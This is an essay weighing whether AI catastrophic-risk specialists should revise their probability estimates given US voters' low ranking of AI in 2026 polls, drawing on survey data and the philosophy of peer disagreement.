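# Should AI risk specialists revise their estimates because the public ranks AI low?

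## The question, and where the public ranks AI at the end of 2026

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause civilization-wide harm because people lose control of them or use them as weapons. The worst form is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the small number of people who study this risk professionally put its probability between several percent and several tens of percent. Voters in the United States rank AI well below the economy, healthcare and immigration when pollsters ask what matters to their vote. The question is whether that low ranking gives the specialists reason to think they have overestimated the danger.

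Suppose a specialist who has worked on AI risk for some years puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, well inside the range common in her field. She then reads that registered voters ranked AI eleventh on a list of sixteen issues. If a colleague whose judgment she respects had told her "2%", she would know roughly how much they disagreed. The voters' ranking doesn't give her a probability, but it may still be evidence of disagreement, since one might expect people who believed in a one-in-five chance of disaster to rank AI higher. Should she keep her estimate at 20%, and if not, what should it be? Whether governments ought to follow public priorities is a separate question, because a politician can have good reasons to defer to voters about what to do while thinking them wrong about what will happen.

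### Credence, peers and rankings

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The specialist's credence of 0.2 means that she is as confident of catastrophe as she would be of drawing the one marked card from a pile of five. Two careful people can hold different credences about the same event because they have different information. Credences should change in response to evidence, and news is evidence against a claim only if it would be less likely to arrive were the claim true. The voters' ranking therefore bears on the 20% only to the extent that voters would have ranked AI higher if the danger really were that large.

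In the philosophy of disagreement, an epistemic peer is someone as well informed about a question as oneself and as good at judging it. In the standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Before they check, neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, and most people agree that each should become less sure. The same friends may not be peers on another question, such as a point of tax law. Voters do not seem to be the specialist's peers on AI catastrophe, because most of them have never studied it. Their combined view could still be informative, since a large number of poorly informed people can sometimes be more accurate together than a few well-informed ones, provided that their errors do not all run in the same direction.

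A ranking shows where a concern falls when people choose among concerns or rate them against one another. It can't be converted into a probability without further assumptions. *Appendix B*, an older questionnaire from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked for probabilities directly. Respondents moved a slider between 0% and 100% to give the likelihood of events such as a global recession or large-scale terrorist attacks within ten years. Each answer is a credence that can be interpreted on its own. People who place AI eleventh have told the pollster only that ten other things matter more to them. One of them could share the specialist's 20% estimate and still put the cost of food first, because the food bill is certain and comes every week. Pollsters have also asked people directly how likely an AI catastrophe is, and those answers are a different kind of evidence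 from rankings.

### The rankings

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, asked registered voters how important each of sixteen issues was to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, with 44% calling it very important. The economy ranked first at 84%, followed by the future of democracy (73%) and healthcare (68%). Pew described AI's place as "fairly low".

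AI's exact rank is less reliable than its general position on the list. Abortion (46%), gun policy (45%), AI (44%), the size of the federal government (43%) and environment and climate policy (41%) sit within five points of one another, so a two-point shift would have moved AI up to a tie for ninth or down to twelfth. Party makes a larger difference. AI ranked ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% of whom called it very important, and twelfth among supporters of Republican candidates, 34% of whom did. This twenty-point gap suggests that the responses reflect political allegiance as well as views of the technology.

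In a much bigger survey, the research company SSRS interviewed more than 100,000 midterm voters for the Associated Press and six other news organisations. *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, reports that about a quarter of voters called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, about half said the same of high prices, and a slim majority said it of government corruption. The margin of sampling error was 0.6 percentage points, so chance does not explain gaps of that size.

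AI's low ranking looks less stark if we also count voters who chose the next answer down, "major". About nine in ten voters then fall into the combined group for the cost of living, and about the same share for corruption, according to exit-poll results published by CBS News (2026). The share for AI is over half. That figure comes from CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which uses it to describe AI data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run, whereas the Associated Press story refers only to AI.

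That difference in wording matters because people worry about data centers and AI for different reasons. Voters have turned firmly against data centers. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (TPM, 2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain their feelings about data centers in their own words. Environmental damage came up most, at 28% of respondents, followed by noise and other harm to quality of life at 15% and utility bills at 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A voter who fears for the local water supply and a voter who fears a machine beyond human control could both call AI data centers a major factor, but the first kind seems to be far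 more common. If anything, then, the "over half" figure overstates how much AI itself mattered to voters, and it is very weak evidence of how much they worry about catastrophe.

The lowest figure of the season came from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, told a *Newsweek* webinar on November 10 that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies, Mills reported. The 1% is so low that voters probably had to pick a single driver of their vote. Such a question counts only first choices, so someone who ranked AI second out of a dozen issues is counted the same as someone who never thinks about it. The same electorate can therefore produce 1%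 on a question about the main reason for a vote and 44% on a question about whether AI is very important.

AI ranks higher in polling outside the context of an American election. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Nigeria and Brazil. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* (June 2026) reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Respondents worried about losing jobs and about misuse by bad actors. This is also the only one of these surveys in which the specialists' own fear, that humans will lose control over advanced systems, comes up plainly, and many respondents described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety.

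| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US registered voters | How important each of 16 issues is to their vote | 44% "very important" (11th) | Economy 84% |
| SSRS, in Boston 25 News | US midterm voters | Which factors were "crucial" | About a quarter | High prices, about half |
| Exit poll, in CBS News | US midterm voters | Which factors were "major" | Over half (AI data centers) | Corruption, about nine in ten |
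| Cygnal, in Mills | US voters after the election | What drove their vote | 1% (last) | AI was the lowest option |
| Public First, in GZERO Media | People in 15 countries | Top concerns for the next five years | Just over a third | Immigration lower |

These surveys don't establish that Americans care less about AI than people in other countries do. Public First's fifteen countries include the United States, and its question differed from the American ones in two ways. It asked about concerns over five years, while Pew asked about one election, and people could apparently name several concerns. Either difference might raise AI's ranking even if opinions were the same. Although AI ranks low as a voting issue in the United States, Public First found that the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people expecting AI to make society worse, ahead of France, Britain and Germany.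 Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most hopeful. About six in ten American midterm voters likewise told SSRS that AI will do more to hurt society than to help it.

The wording and setting of a poll can change even which issue comes first. Between March and October 2025, the polling company Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's biggest problem. Americans most often named politics, as did people in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). A year later, registered voters polled by Pew put the economy first, but they were rating a fixed list for a different purpose. Poll results on general attitudes to AI are also sensitive to wording and setting. *What does the public think about AI*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that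 the American and British publics may be more concerned than optimistic, but that the balance can vary between surveys and many respondents express both feelings at once.

The premise that the public ranks AI low therefore needs narrowing. It is true of the issues that decide votes in the United States, most clearly when voters name the one issue that moved them. It is weaker for the fifteen countries in the Public First poll, and for Americans when pollsters ask about something other than their vote. The surveys also sampled different groups. Pew spoke to registered voters and SSRS to people voting in a midterm, so neither result covers Americans who don't vote, who may well feel differently.

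### Who counts as a specialist, and three answers

An AI risk specialist is someone whose main work is studying or reducing catastrophic risk from AI. The group includes technical researchers who look for ways to keep advanced systems under human control, people who test new models for dangerous abilities, and analysts who write about what governments should do. It excludes most AI researchers, who build systems or make them more capable and may not share the specialists' view of the danger.

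"Specialist" only describes a job, while "expert" also implies reliable judgment, which people dispute in the case of AI risk. A meteorologist counts as an expert because her forecasts can be checked against the weather every day. No existential catastrophe from AI has happened, and human extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, so no specialist has a record of getting this question right. Critics add that people tend to enter the field because they already worry about AI. Defenders reply that the specialists have examined the arguments more closely than anyone else, and that nobody else has a record on the question either. Other groups have some of the relevant skills: engineers who train the systems know firsthand how they behave, and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, can put good probabilities on events a few months or years away.

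People who consider AI risk specialists experts will see the voters' ranking as laypeople disagreeing with experts, while people who don't will see two groups of non-experts disagreeing and will find less reason to side with the specialists, who are a very small group.

People who have thought about the specialist's 20% estimate give three kinds of advice. Some say she should lower it toward the public's view, because a small, self-selected group should give weight to the different outlook of a far larger one. Others say she should keep it, either because a ranking doesn't provide a probability to compare with hers or because most voters haven't looked at the arguments. Still others say she should move toward the view of broad elites, meaning well-informed people outside the field such as AI researchers in general, skilled forecasters, national security professionals and business or policy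 leaders.

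## The case for moving specialist estimates toward the public's view

The argument for lowering the 20% is that careful people make mistakes they often can't find by thinking harder, and another person's contrary conclusion is a sign that they may have made one. Conciliationism is the view that someone who disagrees with an epistemic peer should move their credence substantially toward the peer's. Its defenders wrote mainly about friends, colleagues and fellow experts and did not apply it to opinion polls about AI, so anyone who wants the specialist to move toward voters has to extend the defenders' arguments.

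### Two answers to one restaurant bill

The philosopher David Christensen (2007) works through the restaurant example in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each share is $43. Another becomes just as confident that it is $45. The two have divided bills this way for years, and when their answers have differed, each has been right about half the time. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely. This holds even if the first diner has been right 99% of the time, because the second has too, and at least one of them has made a mistake tonight.

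No calculator can settle the probability of an AI catastrophe as it can settle the bill, so Christensen's case of two weather forecasters is a closer comparison. The forecasters trained together, studied the same data, know the same models and have equally good records, but applying the models takes judgment as well as calculation. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks the first should lower their estimate. A specialist who estimates 20% and hears "2%" from an equally able colleague is in much the same position, except that neither specialist has a record of forecasts to compare.

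Christensen argues that even someone who reasoned correctly may have to become less confident when given evidence that they could be wrong. He imagines the diner facing 17 companions, all expert calculators, who unanimously say $45. The diner would be grossly irrational to stay as confident as before in his answer of $43, even if it later turned out to be correct. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor works out a dosage and then learns that he had earlier received a drug that makes 99% of people bungle such tasks. He has to get the figure checked even if he is one of the lucky 1%, because he can't tell that he is. Other philosophers resist this conclusion. On Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, a correct calculation would still give the diner's answer some support after he learned of the disagreement.

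### Setting the disputed argument aside

People who disagree can always explain the disagreement in their own favour. The diner could reason that the share is $43, so his friend, who said $45, made the mistake. Christensen's independence principle rules this out by asking each person to judge the possible explanations for a disagreement without using the reasoning under dispute. If, judged that way, one's own error explains the disagreement as well as the other person's error does, one should move toward the other person's view.

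The principle still allows us to discount people's opinions on other grounds. A listener can discount a mother's claim that her son is the best violinist in his school because parents tend to overrate their children, and that is true however well this boy plays. Christensen also considers a friend who says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can keep his figure of $43 because he has checked it against the total and she evidently hasn't checked hers.

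Under an independence principle, a specialist can't dismiss voters on the ground that advanced AI systems really would escape human control, since that is the point in dispute. She has to set aside the arguments that persuade her most. She can still say that she has spent years on the subject and most voters have spent a few hours, because that would be true even if AI were harmless. But she also has to consider that nobody in her field has a record of getting this question right, and that many of her colleagues may have joined the field because they were already worried. Independence principles are contested, and Christensen (2018) himself grants that the idea is "problematic in several ways".

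Adam Elga (2007) reaches a similar result in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Two friends watch the same horse races and beforehand consider each other equally good judges. Suppose that whenever they disagree about the winner, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy and would conclude that she is much the better judge, although nobody has told her which horse won any race. Elga calls this absurd, since without some earlier reason to think herself the better judge, the disagreements are no evidence that her friend made most of the mistakes. A specialist would make the same error if she took each new poll that placed AI low as further evidence that the public misjudges AI, because she would grow more confident in her field without having learned anything about AI.

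Elga proposes the equal weight view. When an advisor disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, setting aside your own reasoning on the question, to being right if the two of you disagreed under these conditions. Peers therefore get 50% each. The rule also covers advisors who are not your peers. If you would have given an advisor a one-in-five chance of being the one who is right, you should still give her that chance after she disagrees. The case for the public depends heavily on this part of the rule, because it lets voters deserve some weight without being anybody's peers. Kelly (2010) names Elga as an explicit supporter of the equal weight view and describes Christensen as having considerable sympathy for splitting the difference.

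Elga also describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have discussed souls, rights and the care of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about nearly all of it. Ann therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion and needn't give her view equal weight. If Beth had been wrong often enough, her disagreement should even make Ann more confident. A specialist might likewise discount the views of voters who misunderstand how AI systems work. But voters don't appear to disagree with her on every related question, since most of those in the SSRS survey expect AI to hurt society more than it helps. Where two people share much of their outlook and differ only on a few linked questions, Elga thinks each may have to give the other's view significant weight. He considers such shallow disagreements a small portion of the disputes over hotly contested matters, but he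 still holds that the equal weight view requires much more deference than most people show.

### Lewis's case for modesty

The most demanding version of the argument is in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a 2017 essay by Gregory Lewis, who was then working on the risk of biological catastrophes. He addressed it to effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good they can, and to rationalists, an online community devoted to reasoning well. Concern about AI risk is common in both groups, and Lewis thought both were overconfident in their own judgment. He argued that people should base their credences almost entirely on those of their epistemic peers and superiors, and give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer.

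Lewis begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They examine the same tree and talk through every consideration, and Adam ends with a credence of 0.8 that it is an oak and Beatrice with 0.4. Oliver, who hasn't seen the tree but knows both numbers and that the two are equally skilled, should settle on 0.6, because over 10,000 such trees he would make smaller errors this way than by always favouring one of them. Adam knows everything that Oliver knows about their skills, so he should say 0.6 too. Lewis argues that this doesn't discard what Adam saw when he looked at the leaves, because that already went into his 0.8, and adjusting the average for it would count it twice.

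If a colleague of equal judgment told our specialist "2%", the same rule, a straight average, would move her from 20% to 11%. Lewis concedes that a straight average is only an approximation. In an example he borrows from Hal Finney, two people each see a different one of two hidden coins, and both coins are heads. Each reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Each can then infer that the chance is 100%, because the other would have reported zero after seeing tails. Averaging their reports would leave them at 50%. When people hold different information, the right response may lie outside the range of their opinions.

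Lewis extends the case to larger numbers of people. Many readings from a poor thermometer are more useful than one because their errors partly cancel. In his simplified model, where guesses scatter around the true value, the expected error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. The average of ten guesses has about a third of the expected error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

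Lewis's track-record argument concerns people who disagree with established opinion. He looked at contrarians with a reputation for being right and judged that they beat chance but were still wrong more often than not, so anyone who copied them on every question would do worse than someone who stayed with the consensus. This is his impression, not the result of counting cases, and it doesn't show that any particular contrarian is wrong. Still, a specialist who attributes voters' lack of concern to a bias, such as a reluctance to think about disasters, has to explain why her own field's biases are smaller. Identifying the voters' bias doesn't make her the better judge if she shares it or has a worse one.

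Lewis would let the specialist keep her own analysis. He separates the credence a person holds by her own lights from the credence she holds after taking other people's views into account. Adam can report that the tree looks 80% likely to be an oak to him, but that he puts it at 60% all things considered. Lewis argues that people should usually publish the first figure, because otherwise others will count the same opinion more than once. Suppose Adam starts at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4, and Beatrice moves to 0.6 after talking to Adam and announces only that. Charlie, who arrives at 0.4 by himself, would average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6, whereas the three original opinions average about 0.53. The specialist could therefore keep contributing 20% to debates within her field, and building models that support it, while using a lower figure for her own decisions.

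Many able philosophers reject conciliationism, which seems to require its defenders to be less confident in it. Lewis accepts that views like his are in the minority, but he exempts the norms of modesty from modesty, which he admits is inelegant. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, defends a similar exemption, in which people give ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. Christensen told 3:16 AM that he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. A specialist who shares his doubt should move somewhat less toward the public's view than the argument recommends.

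### Common sense and common consent

Nick Beckstead's proposal is gentler. As Lewis summarises it, "elite common sense" should serve as a prior, and one should hesitate to diverge from it without good reason. A prior is the credence a person starts from before weighing a particular body of evidence. Suppose that well-informed people in general put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration. That is odds of 1 to 49, while the specialist's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. To justify the difference, her evidence would have to be about twelve times as likely to turn up in a world where the danger is real as in one where it isn't. Evidence can be that strong, but arguments that nobody has been able to test against events may not be, since clever people can produce persuasive arguments for false conclusions too.

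Beckstead's approach, unlike Lewis's, has the specialist rely mostly on her own assessment of the evidence once she has a starting point. That starting point is the common sense of elites, so it supports a move toward the public only if elites and the public think alike.

The common consent argument for the existence of God is the closest philosophers have come to arguing from the opinion of people in general. Its premises are that most people believe God exists and that the truth of the belief would explain why it is so widespread. Lewis tests his own method on theism and arrives at a credence of about 0.1, mostly discounting common consent because believers don't form the belief independently of one another. Kelly, who has also written about common consent arguments, holds more generally that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", in a passage that Barnett quotes with approval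 in *Belief Dependence*.

In his treatment of theism, Lewis discounts agreement among specialists too. Philosophers of religion spend more time than anyone else on the arguments about God, and most of them are theists, but people who already believe are more likely to take up the subject. AI risk specialists are open to the same suspicion, since people already worried about AI may be more likely to study its risks. A reader who followed Lewis here would defer to neither the public's majority view nor the specialists', and would look for better judges elsewhere.

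### Whether the public can count as a peer

Lewis's rule covers peers and superiors, so the case for moving toward the public's view needs the further premise that the public as a whole is reliable enough about the probability of an AI catastrophe for its view to deserve weight comparable to the specialists'. That reliability must be judged without using the specialists' own arguments. The public must also assign a lower probability than the specialists do, or there is no disagreement to respond to.

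Individual voters don't meet this standard. The closest case Christensen discusses is disagreement with a stranger whose abilities are unknown. He thinks people should give that disagreement substantial weight unless they think they are much less likely than the average person to make mistakes on the topic. He adds that people often have good reason to favour themselves, because they have more evidence than average or have thought about the question longer. A specialist who has tested AI systems for years has that reason. Her advantage is largest in judging how the systems behave and smallest in putting a percentage on an unprecedented danger, where she has no more of a track record than a voter.

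The premise is more plausible if the public's strength lies in its numbers. Elga accepts that 99 independent peers can swamp a person's own judgment, an effect he attributes to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If 99 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is 60% likely to be right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each is only 40% likely to be right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, because majority voting amplifies the members' tendency to be right or wrong. Similarly, a thousand readings from Lewis's thermometers will average two degrees too high if every thermometer runs two degrees hot.

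A crowd can estimate the number of sweets in a jar well partly because everyone can see the jar. Most voters haven't looked closely at the evidence about AI catastrophe, and if they share a misleading impression of it, polling more of them won't correct the error. Films about hostile robots could push the public's estimate too high, and the absence of any past catastrophe could push it too low. Unless specialists can tell which effect is larger, the size of the crowd gives them little reason to move their estimates in either direction.

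Lewis suggests another method for subjects without established experts. He imagines many people at least as reasonable as himself studying the question and asks whether they would agree with him. When he applies this to his own calculation of how much good a doctor does, he ends up less confident than his analysis alone would make him. The AI risk specialist could do the same. But she would have to imagine voters who had studied the subject, and a poll of voters who haven't is weak evidence of what they would conclude.

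### Whether numbers count when people copy one another

Opinions spread from person to person, which makes the number of people who hold a view harder to interpret. Hahn (2023), in *Individuals, collectives, and individuals in collectives*, points out that even a conversation between two people may be part of a wider social network that influences what each of them thinks. Voters who see the same news and talk to the same neighbours don't form their opinions independently, and neither do specialists who read one another's papers.

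On the usual view, an extra opinion should move you only so far as it is independent of those you have already taken into account. Elga, whom Barnett quotes, considers this "completely uncontroversial". Barnett illustrates it with a logic exam. You look at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the opposite one. You would normally side with Beth and Chad, but if you saw Chad copy from Beth, you would have no more reason to trust their answer than Anna's.

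Jennifer Lackey disputed this in "Disagreement and Belief Dependence" (2013). As Barnett sets out her argument, Chad may have used his own judgment in relying on Beth, by double-checking her answer or at least satisfying himself that she is reliable. In that case his agreement adds something, since Beth's answer has passed a test that Anna's hasn't. If he copied Beth blindly, his opinion adds nothing, but Lackey's explanation is that someone who would copy any answer, however absurd, is not a rational peer in the first place. She concludes that we don't need a rule that dependent opinions among peers count for nothing. Her argument supports giving some weight to a voter who hears a reassuring story about AI, considers where it came from and compares it with her own experience of the technology. Millions of such voters would provide more evidence than the story alone.

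Barnett replies that blind copying doesn't fit so neatly into Lackey's account. Chad and Beth always give the same answer, so they are equally likely to be right and in that sense remain peers. We still need independence to explain why Chad's answer adds nothing. Barnett's other example involves no copying. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people go by how the birds strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method. Barnett concludes that a further opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already heard.

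Lackey seems right that people who check what they hear add some support, and Barnett is right that the amount can be tiny even for a very large group. His chicken example seems to apply to both sides of the AI dispute. If most voters rely on one consideration, perhaps that nothing like this has happened before, and most specialists rely on one family of shared arguments, then neither 100,000 surveyed voters nor a thousand worried specialists can outvote those who disagree with them. The reliability of each way of thinking matters far more than how many people use it.

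A gap in reliability changes the result less than one might expect. Suppose Dawn's method is right 90% of the time, another is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, Dawn's method is right about 69% of the time and the other about 31%. If the other method were right only 60% of the time overall, its chance of being right in a disagreement would fall to about 14%. Now suppose the public's credence is 2% and the specialist's is 20%, and we average them using these chances as weights. The specialist's estimate would fall to about 14.5% in the first case and 17.4% in the second, compared with 11% if both sides were equally reliable. These results depend on the assumed 2%, which can't be derived from a ranking.

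## The case for leaving specialist estimates where they are

Even if the public's credence really were 2%, the specialist might not have to revise her estimate of 20%. On the steadfast view, a person may keep a credence despite disagreement if her evidence supports it. Four arguments favour leaving the specialist's estimate unchanged. Each has a different weak point, and a reader can accept one without the others.

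### Most voters have not examined the question

Kelly's examples of peers include two attentive jurors who sat through the same trial. A voter who has never heard an argument about losing control of AI is more like someone who did not attend the trial. The independence principle allows the specialist to cite this difference as a reason not to treat the voter as a peer.

The AI risk specialist's extra study may not make her more accurate, however. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows the secondary questions thoroughly is an expert in a weak sense. An expert in the strong sense must also hold many true beliefs about the primary questions and be able to answer new ones. The specialist knows the arguments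 on each side and the results of tests on current systems, so she is an expert in the weak sense. She is an expert in the strong sense only if her methods produce accurate estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which her critics doubt.

Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts suffer from much the same biases. This can't be true of every subject. In most fields, knowing more does lead to better answers, and astronomers can predict eclipses when other people can't. But a percentage for an unprecedented disaster looks much more like the judgments Mizrahi has in mind. If he is right about those, a specialist who estimates a 20% risk should have less confidence in that figure, but she would still have no reason to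 adopt the public's view, because one unreliable judgment doesn't correct another.

Under Elga's rule, people who are not peers can still deserve some weight, so voters' lack of study only reduces their influence. A stronger reason to ignore the ranking is that many voters may have no estimate at all. Goldman's "novice" either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them in judging between experts. A voter in that position has no estimate for the specialist to move toward.

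### The ranking might look the same whether or not the danger is large

Litmus paper is useful because it turns red in acid but not in other liquids. Paper that turned red in every liquid would be useless, however carefully we read it. Kelly thinks another person's belief becomes evidence in the same way. If it rains on 80% of the days for which a forecaster predicts rain, her prediction is a reason to expect rain.

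The public's low ranking of AI should not change a specialist's estimate if voters would be equally likely to rank it low whether the risk was large or small. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You would have some reason to believe him until you opened your eyes and saw that he was blindfolded. According to the insensitivity argument, voters are in his position. Imagine two versions of November 2026, one in which the probability of an AI catastrophe is 20% and one in which it is one in a thousand. Voters in both pay the same food prices and medical bills, and none has lived through a catastrophe caused by AI, so most would probably rank AI below the economy in both.

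As stated, though, the premise is probably too strong. If the danger were 20%, some signs of it, such as serious accidents or alarmed officials, would be likely to reach the public before the catastrophe. Those signs would push AI up the ranking, so its low place is slight evidence that they are rare. But a specialist who follows the news already knows how many accidents there have been and can use that information directly. For her, the ranking mainly adds information about how voters reacted.

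The same test applies to polls that rank AI high. If AI rose to third place next year, a specialist would have to ask whether it would also have risen in the safer world, perhaps because of job losses or a popular film. She can't dismiss low rankings as uninformative and then count high ones as confirmation. The argument doesn't discredit polls that ask people directly for a probability, though those answers might be just as insensitive to the actual risk. Someone could test the premise by looking at how people ranked other unfamiliar dangers before anyone knew which would prove serious.

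### Arguments still count after people disagree

Suppose two peers study the same large body of evidence, and one arrives at a credence of 0.8 and the other at 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly objects that this result doesn't depend on what the evidence supports. If it supports 0.2, one peer was right and the other was far too high, yet both must move by the same amount. Averaging can also move a peer further from what the evidence supports. If it supports 0.3 and the two arrive at 0.7 and 0.9, both move to 0.8. Kelly doubts that two people can make a mistaken view reasonable just by averaging their credences.

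On Kelly's total evidence view, someone who learns of a disagreement keeps her original evidence and gains two new facts, her own judgment of that evidence and her peer's. The new facts matter because they bear on whether she has made a mistake. How much the original evidence and the new facts each count varies from case to case. In the restaurant case, Kelly thinks the diner can dismiss the answer of $450 simply because he knows that the total bill is less than that. The specialist has no fact about AI that is as decisive.

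Kelly also rejects the opposite extreme, on which someone who has reasoned correctly may ignore a peer who disagrees. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and is almost certain that her proof is sound. A colleague studies it carefully and calls it unsound. A second colleague independently agrees, then a third, and eventually the whole profession. By then it would be unreasonable for her to remain almost certain, even though the proof is sound. She should therefore have become somewhat less confident after the first colleague's verdict. Otherwise she could have remained just as confident after each later verdict and never changed her mind.

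Some philosophers think Kelly still gives peers too little weight. Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but thinks the equal weight view, or something close to it, must be correct.

On Kelly's view, the specialist's estimate should depend on how good her arguments are. If they support 20%, uninformed voters give her very little reason to move, because they are not her peers and have not examined her reasoning. If her arguments support only 2%, she should lower her estimate even if she never sees a poll. She may not be able to tell which case she is in. Kelly admits that failing to appreciate a good objection can feel just like seeing through a bad one. Her arguments also rely on guesses about systems that nobody has built yet, which makes them much weaker than a proof, so careful criticism from informed people should move her more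 than it should move the mathematician.

Unlike Elga, Kelly thinks a disagreement can itself show that someone is not a peer. In one example, a student seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar, but over the semester he defends his views with flimsy arguments and answers objections poorly. Kelly thinks you may reasonably stop regarding him as a peer, provided that the student's arguments really are poor and you haven't become too dogmatic to appreciate them. A specialist can't judge voters this way from a ranking, because a ranking contains none of their reasons.

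### Yudkowsky on when to doubt the prevailing view

*Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. In one of its opening examples, a doctor recommends eating less and exercising, while educated-sounding economics bloggers recommend the Shangri-La Diet, which involves consuming large quantities of flavourless, high-calorie food at set times of day. Someone who follows what Yudkowsky calls modest epistemology would decide mainly by asking who is in a position to know better. Yudkowsky thinks we should instead look at how the prevailing view came about, without deciding in advance to be humble or arrogant.

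Yudkowsky uses share prices as an example of a system that deserves deference. If an amateur thinks a share is overpriced, any professional who spotted the same error could profit by trading on it, and that trading would remove the error. Most institutions have no such mechanism. Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three groups. Some decision-makers don't benefit from deciding well. Sometimes a person knows the answer, but the decision-maker can't tell that this person is right. And sometimes people are stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, though everyone might gain if they all changed together. He applied this reasoning to the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money at enormous cost to the country, and whose officials did not bear that cost themselves.

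No mechanism like a stock market corrects public opinion about AI. A voter gains almost nothing by estimating the risk accurately, because a single vote rarely decides an election, and nobody profits by correcting other voters. Many of the people who know most about advanced systems work for the companies that sell them, so voters can't easily tell whom to believe. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the low ranking therefore isn't evidence that the public collectively knows something the specialists have missed.

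Specialists don't face strong pressure to correct their errors either. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% without giving a date will lose little if the estimate is much too high. Yudkowsky is also defending his own position, since he has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. His argument removes a reason for deferring to the public, but it doesn't show that any particular dissenter is right. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2017) concludes that people who claim to detect problems the average voter misses ought to have decent evidence that they are better judges.

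Explanations of why other people go wrong are also easy to invent. *Living in an inadequate world*, a later chapter of the book, warns that building this kind of background model is perilous. It also describes how Yudkowsky treated himself with an imported drug for Candida, a yeast that can cause infections, after doctors had failed to identify it. A reader commented that this did not reflect very badly on the doctors, who often treat the most likely cause first and wait to see whether the patient comes back. A patient who knows that a treatment has failed has information that his doctor lacked. Similarly, the specialist's best claim to know better than voters is that she has seen more than they have.

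*Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* endorses the book's thesis but calls it fairly obvious, and questions whether anyone holds the extreme modesty the book attacks. Lewis comes close, but even he would not count an uninformed public among a specialist's peers. He and Yudkowsky could therefore agree about the poll while disagreeing about how far the specialist should defer to other experts.

### How an outsider could recognise expertise

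Goldman asks how someone who can't assess the technical arguments could reasonably trust one supposed expert over another. He proposes five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, interests and biases, and track records.

An outsider who can't check an argument's premises may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman considers this a reasonable though inconclusive sign of expertise, and warns that fluent debaters can seem better informed than they are. A reader could count the unanswered objections in an exchange between an AI risk specialist and a critic. That method works better for questions about how AI systems behave than for the final 20% estimate, which depends on many judgments that neither side can defend in detail.

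Agreement among experts counts for less when they had the same teachers. Kelly takes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, and those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. The students hadn't all reached their teachers' conclusions independently. An outsider who hears that many AI risk specialists are worried should therefore ask how many of them would have noticed if the early arguments had been wrong.

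Credentials are weak evidence that someone can forecast AI risk. A doctorate in computer science shows that someone understands computing, and no established body certifies people to forecast human extinction. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many qualifications.

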